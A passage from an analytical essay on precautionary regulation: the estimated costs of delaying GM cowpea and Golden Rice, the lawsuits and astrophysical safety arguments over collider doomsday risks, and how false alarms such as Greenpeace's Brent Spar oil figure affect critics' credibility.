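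*Opportunities for Orphan Crops*, published in 2022, values the cowpea's benefits to Nigeria at $336 million, less than half the earlier estimate even when that estimate excludes nutritional benefits. By its estimate, farmers would receive more than three-quarters of the gain, whereas Wesseler and colleagues expected two-thirds to go to shoppers. For Ghana, the 2022 study estimates $19 million, with a possible range of $5.6 million to $125 million.

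Nigerian farmers got the genetically modified cowpea about four years after the planned date of 2017. A four-year delay would cost $125 million to $176 million, based on Wesseler and colleagues' figures. Regulators and campaigners would be responsible for the whole loss only if the seed had been ready on time and farmers could have bought it.

The same model also shows why raising doubts can be an effective tactic. A government that expects to learn more by waiting can justify a delay if the possible harm is worth only about 68 per cent of the benefits it gives up. Opponents therefore may only need to raise enough uncertainty shortly before a decision, without showing that a crop's dangers exceed its benefits.

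Advocates of GM crops have published far larger totals. *Suppressing Growth* (2016), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours new technology, estimated that restrictions could cost low- and lower-middle-income countries up to $1.5 trillion by 2050. This is an upper limit that covers much of Asia as well as Africa, but people often quote it as if it were the expected cost to Africa alone.

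A rough comparison suggests that the $1.5 trillion estimate is too high. Wesseler and colleagues' higher figures imply a total loss of about $5.3 billion if the five crops in the table never reached farmers. The five countries had around 300 million people, and all low- and lower-middle-income countries together had about 12 times as many, so scaling up by population gives roughly $60 billion. To reach $1.5 trillion, each country would have to lose the equivalent of more than 20 such crops. That could happen only if laboratories developed many valuable new GM crops and farmers adopted them widely. The two totals may treat future gains differently, so this comparison shows only that the larger one depends on a very optimistic view of the technology.

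### Golden Rice

The most famous claim that opposition to GM crops has harmed people concerns Golden Rice in Asia. This rice has added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind young children and make them more likely to die of infections. The Swiss and German scientists who developed the rice announced it in 2000 and wanted poor farmers to have it without paying a licence fee.

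Greenpeace called golden rice a false solution. In 2001 it argued that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, so the criticism had some merit. In 2005 researchers at the seed company Syngenta produced rice with up to 23 times as much, but Greenpeace continued to oppose it. Protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines in 2013, and in 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter asking Greenpeace to end its campaign.

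The harm from delaying Golden Rice can be calculated much as for cowpeas, except that the main benefit is health. Suppose that vitamin A deficiency kills 10,000 children a year in some country, and the rice would halve the risk for those who eat it. If 30 per cent of the children at risk ate it, a year's delay would lead to 1,500 more deaths. If only 5 per cent did, it would lead to 250. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that a decade's delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India.

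That estimate was calculated as if the rice had been ready for farmers from the start of the decade. The better version did not exist until 2005, and breeders then had to cross it into local varieties. Early field trials gave disappointing yields, so the developers had to switch to a different line. Regulation and vandalism slowed this work, but much of the delay was technical, and campaigners are not responsible for that part.

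They bear more responsibility for what happened after the rice was ready. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting. MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, joined Greenpeace and others in asking the courts to intervene, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit. The court cited the precautionary principle and a lack of scientific agreement on safety, although regulators in several countries had judged the rice safe to eat.

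The number of children this ruling harms depends on how many get enough vitamin A from other sources. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008, before anyone there could grow Golden Rice, as the government handed out vitamin capsules and companies fortified food. The more children those programmes reach, the smaller the benefit of the rice. It would matter most to poor families in remote areas, who eat a lot of rice and are the hardest to reach with capsules.

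## How courts and physicists handled claims that colliders could destroy the Earth

Judges in Kenya and the Philippines held back genetically modified crops in the name of precaution. When judges in the United States and Europe faced the much larger claim that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth, they did not stop the experiment or decide whether the claim was true.

The lawsuits concerned two particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island began colliding the nuclei of gold atoms in 2000. The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) occupies a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border and mainly collides protons. It belongs to CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory near Geneva.

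### The three feared events

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. A collision might squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to create a microscopic black hole, which could settle inside the Earth and swallow it. This would take a long time. The black hole would be far smaller than an atom, and atoms are almost entirely empty space, so it would rarely hit anything it could absorb.

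Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei and might turn them into more strange matter. The legal article *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes the end state as a single strangelet with roughly the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) lists five conditions for this disaster. Strange matter must be stable, negative strangelets must be able to last, the collider must make one, it must survive being slowed down, and it must then keep fusing with nuclei. Physicists have strong theoretical arguments against the first three.

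Vacuum decay would be worse still. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of space in the lower state. The bubble would expand at the speed of light, and nothing could live inside it.

### The lawsuits

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, asking whether the Brookhaven collider might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. He added that it might produce strangelets, but called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", as the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Reporters took up the story. Wagner sued to stop the collider in 1999 and again in 2000, without success.

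In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the LHC. They warned of black holes, strangelets and magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which opponents of the Calvert Cliffs reactors had used effectively in 1971. The act requires an environmental impact statement for every "major Federal action", so even a victory would only have forced a pause while officials wrote one.

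Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) that September for lack of jurisdiction. She held that U.S. involvement in the LHC was not a major federal action, since the country had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. The collider was not running at the time, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* noted. A faulty electrical connection had damaged it a few days after it was switched on, and repairs took more than a year.

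Wagner appealed and lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), this time for lack of standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The injury must involve a "credible threat of harm", and the judges found Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". They added that the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no ruling could have stopped the LHC. By then it was running at about half its full energy, according to Zyga's *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (2010).

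The government had also made a stranger argument, which the law-review editor Ashley Tan describes. The government claimed that the injury was not personal to the plaintiff, because anything that harmed him in this way would also destroy the whole world. By that reasoning, nobody could sue over a disaster that threatened everyone. The appeal judges did not adopt this argument.

The European cases also failed. A Swiss court dismissed one in 2008 because a treaty protects CERN from lawsuits in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. In Germany, a plaintiff asked the courts to make the government use its membership of CERN to prevent full-power operation. The plaintiff lost and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to take up the case in 2010.

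American courts came closest to judging the danger with the phrase "credible threat of harm." But the Ninth Circuit's three-page decision does not mention cosmic rays or black holes, so it is not evidence that the physicists were right. It shows how courts usually deal with a tiny chance of vast harm. They ask whether the threat is credible, rather than multiplying the chance by the harm, and treat anything below that threshold as no injury. This stops people from blocking a project just by imagining a large enough disaster, though it would also shut out someone with a sound argument for a small but real risk.

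### How cosmic rays became a safety argument

The physicists' main argument is that if high-energy collisions could destroy a planet, cosmic rays should have destroyed the Earth by now. These particles from space have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can produce. CERN's safety group calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes of collisions on Earth.

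The argument works well for vacuum decay because a bubble would spread at the speed of light wherever it started. Piet Hut and Martin Rees made this argument in 1983, long before either lawsuit.

The cosmic-ray argument works less well for strangelets and black holes. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving very fast. A fast black hole could pass straight through the Earth, and a fast strangelet would be less likely to react with the matter around it. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels out, so a new object could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

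For strangelets, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked instead at cosmic rays that hit one another in open space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions visible to astronomers. From the number of explosions astronomers do see, the three physicists calculated that the risk from Brookhaven was below 1 in 500 million for each year of operation.

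The argument about black holes changed several times. In 1999 Brookhaven's reviewers said no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one. In 2001 theorists pointed out that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second. In 2003 CERN's reviewers accepted this possibility but said the black holes would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed this evaporation, and in 2004 William Unruh, one of the physicists whose work supported the prediction, called it "an open question" in a paper he co-wrote. He later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

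In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore assumed that the black holes would not evaporate and calculated how fast they would grow. Johnson sets out their steps. In a universe with seven dimensions, a black hole would need at least six billion years to consume the Earth, and the expanding Sun would probably have engulfed the planet by then. With five dimensions, it might need only 300,000 years. That was too short to be reassuring, so Giddings and Mangano looked for objects dense enough to stop even a fast black hole.

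Neutron stars are dense enough to stop such black holes, but their magnetic fields slow incoming cosmic rays so much that the collisions may be weaker than those in the LHC. White dwarfs, the compact remains of stars like the Sun, are less dense, and their magnetic fields can also slow cosmic rays too much. But Giddings and Mangano found eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, some would have stopped inside these stars and destroyed them long ago. The stars still exist, so either such collisions do not make stable black holes or the black holes grow too slowly to be dangerous.

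A disaster would also require that the black holes not evaporate and that they quickly lose their electric charge. If they stayed charged, those made by cosmic rays would have gotten stuck inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through a white dwarf. They answered another of Plaga's arguments within three weeks, but as of late 2009 they had not answered this one. CERN also overstated Giddings and Mangano's finding of "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Its safety group changed this to "no conceivable danger", and its scientific policy committee wrote that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger.

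### How small a risk is small enough

Critics who had not sued raised better objections to the safety reviews than the plaintiffs did. Adrian Kent, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, asked what level of risk would be acceptable, a question the reviewers had hardly considered.

The limit that Dar and colleagues calculated comes to 1 in 50 million over the Brookhaven collider's planned ten years. They called it "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population:

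1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 people = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same average death toll is at least as bad. Dar and colleagues had also written that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, which their limit allowed, would make the Earth's destruction more likely than not over that period.

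The first version of Brookhaven's own review made a worse mistake when it said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the phrase and refined their calculations, which tightened the limits tenfold. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent notes that they also stopped claiming to know what risk was acceptable, and conceded that strangelets with certain properties would invalidate every limit based on observation. The government had based its authorisation of the collider partly on the first version, and Kent knew of no effort to seek approval again.

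Kent took a possible standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the risk of an event that would kill about five people to 1 in a million a year. Applying the same standard to six billion people gives a limit of roughly 1 in a million billion a year. Counting future generations would make that limit about ten million times stricter.

These numbers are upper limits. The astronomical evidence alone allows at most 120 deaths, and the true figure may be zero. The Brookhaven reviewers also had theoretical reasons to think a disaster impossible, and their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* calls the scenarios "firmly excluded". Kent's calculation also leaves out the benefits of research, which Kent doubts would have persuaded anyone to accept 120 certain deaths. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. That reply is weak, because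 insurers and safety regulators routinely make the same kind of calculation.

Kent's proposed standard is harder to defend. An asteroid ten kilometres wide has about a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth in any year, so the standard would require the risk from a collider to be ten million times lower. Nobody could show that a risk is that low unless their argument were almost certainly free of mistakes.

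### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this last difficulty into a formula. When experts calculate a tiny risk, they are really giving the risk on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

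Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the sum is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report contains a mistake.

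Ord and colleagues had good reasons to think serious mistakes are common. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

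In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a real flaw in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected the argument and still calculated that the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year.

The formula's result therefore depends heavily on how likely a disaster would be if the argument failed. In the table, the report's figure stays at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw stays at 1 in 1,000.

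| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admitted that the hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flawed argument would then have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They thought it overconfident to assume this without further evidence, and said that the safety report should not be the last word.

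A defender of the LHC could offer such evidence. Even without the white dwarf argument, a disaster would require several unlikely things to be true at once. Suppose that extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that do not evaporate, and black holes that lose their charge each have a 1 in 100 chance, and that these chances are independent. The chance of all three is then 1 in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the white dwarf argument is flawed, the risk falls to 1 in 10 billion, or fewer than one expected death. These chances are invented and may not be independent, since one deep error in physics could affect all three. But they show why separate safety arguments give more assurance than one argument held with great confidence. Ord and colleagues make the same point when they praise Giddings and Mangano.

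Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless, but they argue that their formula does not forbid it, because not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own paper could be wrong. Even with a 90 per cent chance that it is, the risk in their first example would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

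*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to Mangano, who had spoken of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> at an Oxford conference. If a safety assessment has a 1 in 100 chance of containing an error, a figure that small is a poor guide to the real risk. But the 1 in 100 is not the chance of disaster, because a machine can be safe even if the assessment of it is flawed.

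### What a judge could have done

In a 2009 article, Johnson considers how a judge might have decided a collider case if one had reached a full hearing. American courts can halt an activity before trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer much more if the request were refused than the defendant would if it were granted. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the decision would depend on whether the questions were serious. Judges cannot check the equations themselves, and expert witnesses would be of limited help because most qualified physicists have careers that depend on colliders.

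Multiplying the probability by the harm, as Judge Hand had done for barges, does not settle the matter either. The federal judge Richard Posner applied this rule to the Brookhaven collider in a 2004 book. He put the benefits at $2.1 billion, the costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of extinction at 1 in a million over ten years, and the loss from extinction at $500 trillion, which gave a net loss of $100 million. Johnson made the benefits somewhat larger and the value of a life somewhat smaller, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. Counting everyone who might live in the next five billion years raised the loss from extinction to almost $4 septillion, a 4 followed by 24 zeros. With a loss that large, even a chance of 1 in a million billion would outweigh the benefits.

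Johnson found one precedent that favours the plaintiffs. In 1946 an appeals court stopped a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because a landslide might hit a train on the railway below. The judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Read literally, that rule would also forbid running the railway, since trains carry some risk to life. The comparison with colliders is also weak because the trial court had found that the mining would probably make the ground slip, whereas nobody has ever seen a strangelet or a microscopic black hole.

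Johnson proposed that judges examine the scientists instead of the science, asking how new the theory is, how error-prone the work looks, and whether groupthink or self-interest could have affected it. CERN fares poorly by these criteria, because all five members of its 2008 safety group worked in its theory division and its reasons for confidence had changed twice in nine years. Johnson took no position on whether to stop the LHC, but thought the complaint deserved a proper hearing.

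This test can identify reasons to distrust a safety review, but it cannot show that the review is wrong. Most large laboratories would do badly on it, since the people who understand an experiment best usually want it to go ahead. Reviewers may have changed their arguments to defend a conclusion they had already reached, or because a theory had come into doubt, as good scientists would. The test therefore supports ordering an independent review more than it supports banning an experiment.

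### Whether the critics were useful

The plaintiffs' warning looks like a false alarm, and they had no good answer to the evidence from the survival of white dwarfs. No court or government restricted the colliders in response, so this was not a case of overcaution. The lawsuits did not delay the LHC, although an electrical fault did by more than a year.

Public worry led to better safety reviews. Brookhaven's director commissioned one within weeks of Wagner's letter, and CERN set up its 2008 safety group after questions from journalists and the public. The lawsuits contributed little. In 2007, months before Wagner and Sancho sued, Giddings and Mangano were already working to repair weaknesses that other physicists' research had revealed. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found the errors in Brookhaven's safety argument by reading it closely.

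Physicists now examine such risks before anyone builds a collider. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) assessed a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They ruled out charged stable black holes and used white dwarfs and neutron stars to study the other kinds.

CERN's John Ellis told colleagues in August 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to start the LHC, and that within weeks they would know the safety group was right. The LHC's safe operation counts against some of the warnings, including one from Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who opposed the collider. He had calculated that the world might end a little more than five years after full-energy collisions began, and the machine has run at close to full energy since 2015.

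But safe running cannot show that a risk was tiny. If a collider had a 20 per cent chance of destroying the Earth each year, it would still get through ten years unharmed about 11 per cent of the time. Ten safe years therefore barely help to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from a risk of zero, and they cannot rule out a black hole that would take 300,000 years to grow. The case for the LHC's safety depends on the survival of old white dwarfs and the theory of black holes, much as it did before the machine was switched on.

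## What false alarms do to a critic's credibility

The collider plaintiffs sued over only one kind of machine, but Greenpeace and NRDC (the group behind the Alar warning) raise new alarms year after year. An error in one campaign may therefore make people less willing to believe the next. How much less depends, or should depend, on the rest of the group's record.

### How much one error should count

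Suppose there are two kinds of critic. Careful critics' warnings prove true 80 per cent of the time, and careless critics' warnings 40 per cent. A listener who knows nothing about a critic thinks both kinds equally likely. Each time events settle a warning, the listener can update with Bayes' rule:

new odds that the critic is careful = old odds × P(this result if careful) ÷ P(this result if careless)

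A true warning multiplies the odds that the critic is careful by 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2. A false alarm multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. After eight true warnings and two false alarms, the odds are about 28 to 1. One more false alarm lowers them to about 9.5 to 1.

| Critic's record | Chance that the critic is careful | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| One false alarm | 25% | 50% |
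| Eight true warnings, two false alarms | 97% | 79% |
| Eight true warnings, three false alarms | 90% | 76% |
| Eight true warnings, five false alarms | 51% | 61% |

A single error lowers the established critic's credibility by three percentage points and the newcomer's by ten. But after three errors in a row, the established critic is about as believable as a stranger.

Listeners should not weigh all false alarms equally, as the arithmetic does. They can learn little about how careful a critic is from a warning that was reasonable given the evidence at the time, like the one about saccharin, but they can learn more from a botched measurement.

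Counting false alarms is also not enough to judge how useful a critic is. Suppose that 10 of 100 new chemicals are dangerous, and that a critic warns about 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 safe ones. More than half of the warnings are false, but a chemical the critic warns about has a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 10 per cent before the warning. Another critic warns about all 100. This critic misses no dangers, but the chance that a chemical is dangerous stays at 10 per cent after a warning, so listeners learn nothing. To distinguish between the two critics, people need to know which chemicals each one examined and chose not to warn about, and campaign groups seldom announce this.

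### What people do after false alarms

Most of the evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from weather warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a forecast of the overnight low, and some also got a recommendation from a decision aid. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), one version of the aid recommended salting 45 times and was wrong 29 times, while another recommended it 56 times and was wrong 38 times. People followed the second version less often and trusted it less, though the effect was moderate.

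The share of false alarms differed by only four percentage points, 64 per cent against 68. But just two of the second aid's 11 extra recommendations were correct, so participants had some reason to discount them. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the release on the study carried by InsuranceNewsNet, reports that there were 354 participants and that warnings worked best when they gave the probability of freezing. That makes sense, because someone who has been told the chance is 30 per cent is not surprised by a mild night.

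Outside the laboratory, the effect is harder to detect. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings in 2008 were false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter noted that researchers had found little evidence that false alarms make people less likely to respond. They used differences in the false-alarm rate across the United States to explain casualties from 1986 onwards. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado was more likely to kill people where the local false-alarm rate had recently been high. Casualty figures cannot show that the victims ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, but the result fits the road-salting experiment.

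Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. They give fewer false alarms, but they also miss more tornadoes and leave residents less time to take cover. Their skill had not changed, Simmons said, and without more skill they can reduce false alarms only by missing more tornadoes. Critics of industry likewise can't raise fewer false alarms without missing more real hazards, unless they get better at telling the two apart.

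These findings probably overstate the cry-wolf effect for campaign groups. A weather service repeatedly warns the same people, who have to take shelter and who learn within hours whether the storm arrived. A warning about a pesticide may take decades to confirm or refute, and most of the public never hears the outcome. Growers or manufacturers bear much of the cost of acting on it. People learn about a campaign group's errors mainly from journalists and opponents, so the reaction depends on the source and the audience.

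### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust builds slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it. The evidence was a survey in which participants rated how 45 pieces of news about a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White (2006) re-analysed the answers of 103 people in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and covered-up problems were among the most damaging items.

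Part of this asymmetry may come from the choice of industry. Eiser and White described 12 events, half of them good and half bad, and set them at either a nuclear plant or a pharmaceutical company, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect for the nuclear plant, but good news had the larger effect for the pharmaceutical company. People more readily accept news that fits what they already believe. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) similarly found that people's initial trust affected how they responded to news about nuclear power and the food supply.

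Even a disaster may change fewer minds than one would expect. Eiser surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident and again afterwards. Their opposition grew only modestly, and their earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

If campaign groups are judged in the same way, their supporters will forgive a false alarm and their opponents will treat it as proof that they were right all along. People who had no firm view of the group are the most likely to change their minds, and they may also be the people it most needs to persuade.

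### Predictions that expire

A critic who gives a date for a catastrophe makes it easy to see if the forecast was wrong. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) examined forecasts of climate catastrophe. They found 79 dating back to the first Earth Day in 1970, and the dates of 48 had passed uneventfully by the end of 2020, according to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones put it an average of 21 years away.

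About 43 per cent of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Some forecasters issued a new date when the old one passed. The summary names the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who described some predictions of environmental collapse as nearly certain, and Prince Charles, now King Charles III.

A record of 48 failures in 48 attempts is less damning than it sounds. As Rode points out, people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing, because nobody would be around to record a success. Some of the warnings were also conditional. Prince Charles spoke of irretrievable collapse unless governments acted, and a deadline for action can pass without a visible sign of whether it was right. But forecasters who can never be shown wrong can't build up a good record either.

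Rode and Fischbeck's main worry is that the public hears most from the least careful forecasters, and may blame climate science when those forecasters turn out to be wrong. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts and other people in fewer than half, but forecasts that mentioned it had a smaller presence online. The argument is plausible, but Rode and Fischbeck did not measure any loss of trust.

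They advise scientists to regularly make smaller predictions over shorter periods. In the Bayesian example, such predictions give a newcomer a record. Someone whose only prediction is a disaster 20 years away is still a newcomer, in the first row of the table.

### The Brent Spar affair

The best-documented error by a large campaign group concerns the Brent Spar, a floating oil-storage buoy in the North Sea. In 1995 Shell no longer needed the buoy and planned, with the British government's approval, to sink it in about 7,000 feet of water in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, and drivers in continental Europe boycotted Shell's petrol stations. In Germany people damaged fifty stations, two with fire-bombs, and Greenpeace had to remind its supporters that it did not condone violence. On 16 June, the historian Hacke (2023) recounts, Greenpeace said that the Brent Spar still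 held more than 5,500 tonnes of oil, while Shell had put the figure at 100 tonnes. Shell called off the sinking four days later.

Greenpeace's figure came from faulty sampling. Schoon (1995), in *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology*, explains that the activists lowered containers down the vent pipes to the storage tanks. The containers came up with oil in them, and Greenpeace concluded that oil filled the top 60 feet of the 300-foot tanks. But the containers may only have collected oil trapped in the pipes. Blocked pipes also kept the activists from sampling two other tanks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995), so the claim about thousands of tonnes seems to have depended on one badly sampled tank.

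The mistake emerged when Greenpeace corresponded with Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian certification body that Shell had hired to list what was on board. In early September Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, apologised in a letter to Shell. He wrote that Greenpeace had often described its results as provisional, but had told Shell's board on 19 June that the sampling showed a particular quantity of oil. He withdrew only that number and maintained that Shell's scientific case for dumping had fundamental flaws. Two marine scientists at a government-funded laboratory agreed. They said Shell had understated in its evidence how many species live in the deep sea and had ignored undersea storms, which could bring pollution towards the surface.

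Det Norske Veritas finished its inventory in October and found up to 100 tons of oil. Greenpeace had overstated the amount by a factor of at least 50. *Study Finds Shell Underestimated Oil Threat* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) gives Shell's own estimate as 53 tons, which would mean that Shell had underestimated the amount by a factor of about two.

Greenpeace's false number probably did little to win the campaign. The Independent, in *Greenpeace to slash staff and spending*, agreed with Greenpeace that the claim came in the campaign's last few days and made little impact. Before that, Greenpeace had relied almost entirely on Shell's own figures for the pollutants on board. Its main argument was the moral one that if households had to sort their rubbish, an oil company should not be allowed to throw its own into the sea.

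Greenpeace made other false claims too. An advertisement had accused Shell of dumping 14,500 tonnes of "toxic litter", but that was the weight of the whole buoy, and only about 130 tonnes of it was thought to be troublesome. Pearce (1996), in *Greenpeace*, describes a 1994 advertisement that showed a baby with a grossly enlarged head and called the child a victim of nuclear tests. Britain's advertising regulator concluded that radiation had not caused the child's condition. A listener who considers the whole record should lose much more trust in Greenpeace over several careless claims in two years than over one misplaced sample.

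### What the error cost Greenpeace

Karsten Smid of Greenpeace Germany told DW in *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (2005) that the affair had badly damaged the organisation's credibility. Hacke quotes the political scientist Grant Jordan as saying that Greenpeace hurt its own brand more than Shell's.

The income and membership figures do not support this, because the decline began years earlier. Greenpeace had 4.8 million paying supporters in 1990 and 3.1 million at the start of 1995. Its worldwide income fell from more than $178 million in 1991 to about $131 million. The organisation announced large job cuts a week after the apology. European Voice (1995) mentioned the overestimate, the apology and the lay-offs in one sentence, as if they were connected. The Independent attributed the cuts to falling income, a change of strategy and the need to replace old ships.

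Opinion polls show no collapse in trust either. In June 1995, before the error came to light, The Independent cited polls in which people trusted information from environmental groups 11 times more than information from the government. Squall's *Brent Spar Campaign Vindicated By Public* (1996) reports a telephone poll of 1,000 people from January 1996, in which almost 74 per cent of those who knew of the Brent Spar wanted Greenpeace to keep campaigning against the dumping of oil platforms. Squall is an activist magazine, so this result calls for some caution. A more neutral source is ARK's *Northern Ireland Social Attitudes Survey* (1996), in which people rated how far they trusted various groups to help the country make the right decisions about the environment. For environmental groups, 37 per cent chose "a lot of trust" and 46 per cent "some trust", while for scientists the figures were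 15 and 54 per cent.

None of these polls repeated the same question before and after the apology, so they could easily have missed a modest loss of credibility. Their questions were also mostly about environmental groups in general. They are good evidence only that the error did not ruin the movement.

Greenpeace also kept its influence. In 1998 the governments that protect the north-east Atlantic banned the dumping of steel oil installations at sea, as the campaign had wanted. In the same years Greenpeace was campaigning against genetically modified crops, and the European Union stopped approving new ones. Mad cow disease was a major reason, but a discredited organisation would have found it harder to benefit.

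### Whether allies and later warnings suffer

An error by one group should hardly affect trust in another that uses different people and methods. Greenpeace's mistake with the vent pipes is not evidence against a university laboratory's measurements. But people generalise to some extent. When Eiser and White told participants about a doctor who had wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor fell considerably, and trust in doctors in general fell by less.

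That experiment concerned false reassurance, which may damage trust more widely than a false alarm does. Times Higher Education reports polls from the mad cow affair, when the British government's assurances about beef proved false. The share of the public with little or no confidence in government scientists rose from 54 per cent in 1993 to 62 per cent in 1996. Environmental groups do not seem to have suffered similarly after the Brent Spar. In a survey that The Independent reported in 2003, the British public was still more likely to trust environmental or consumer groups than government advice on scientific questions.

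The clearest lasting damage was to the campaign's own argument. Greenpeace had overestimated the quantity of oil, but many people came to believe it had been wrong about everything to do with the Brent Spar. Greenpeace calls this a "persistent media myth", according to Reuters Events. Similarly, Alar's breakdown product causes cancer in animals, but many journalists later treated the Alar scare as baseless. In both cases an exaggerated number made it easy to dismiss a claim that did not depend on it, and opponents had a strong incentive to encourage the confusion.

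### Whether a correction repairs the damage

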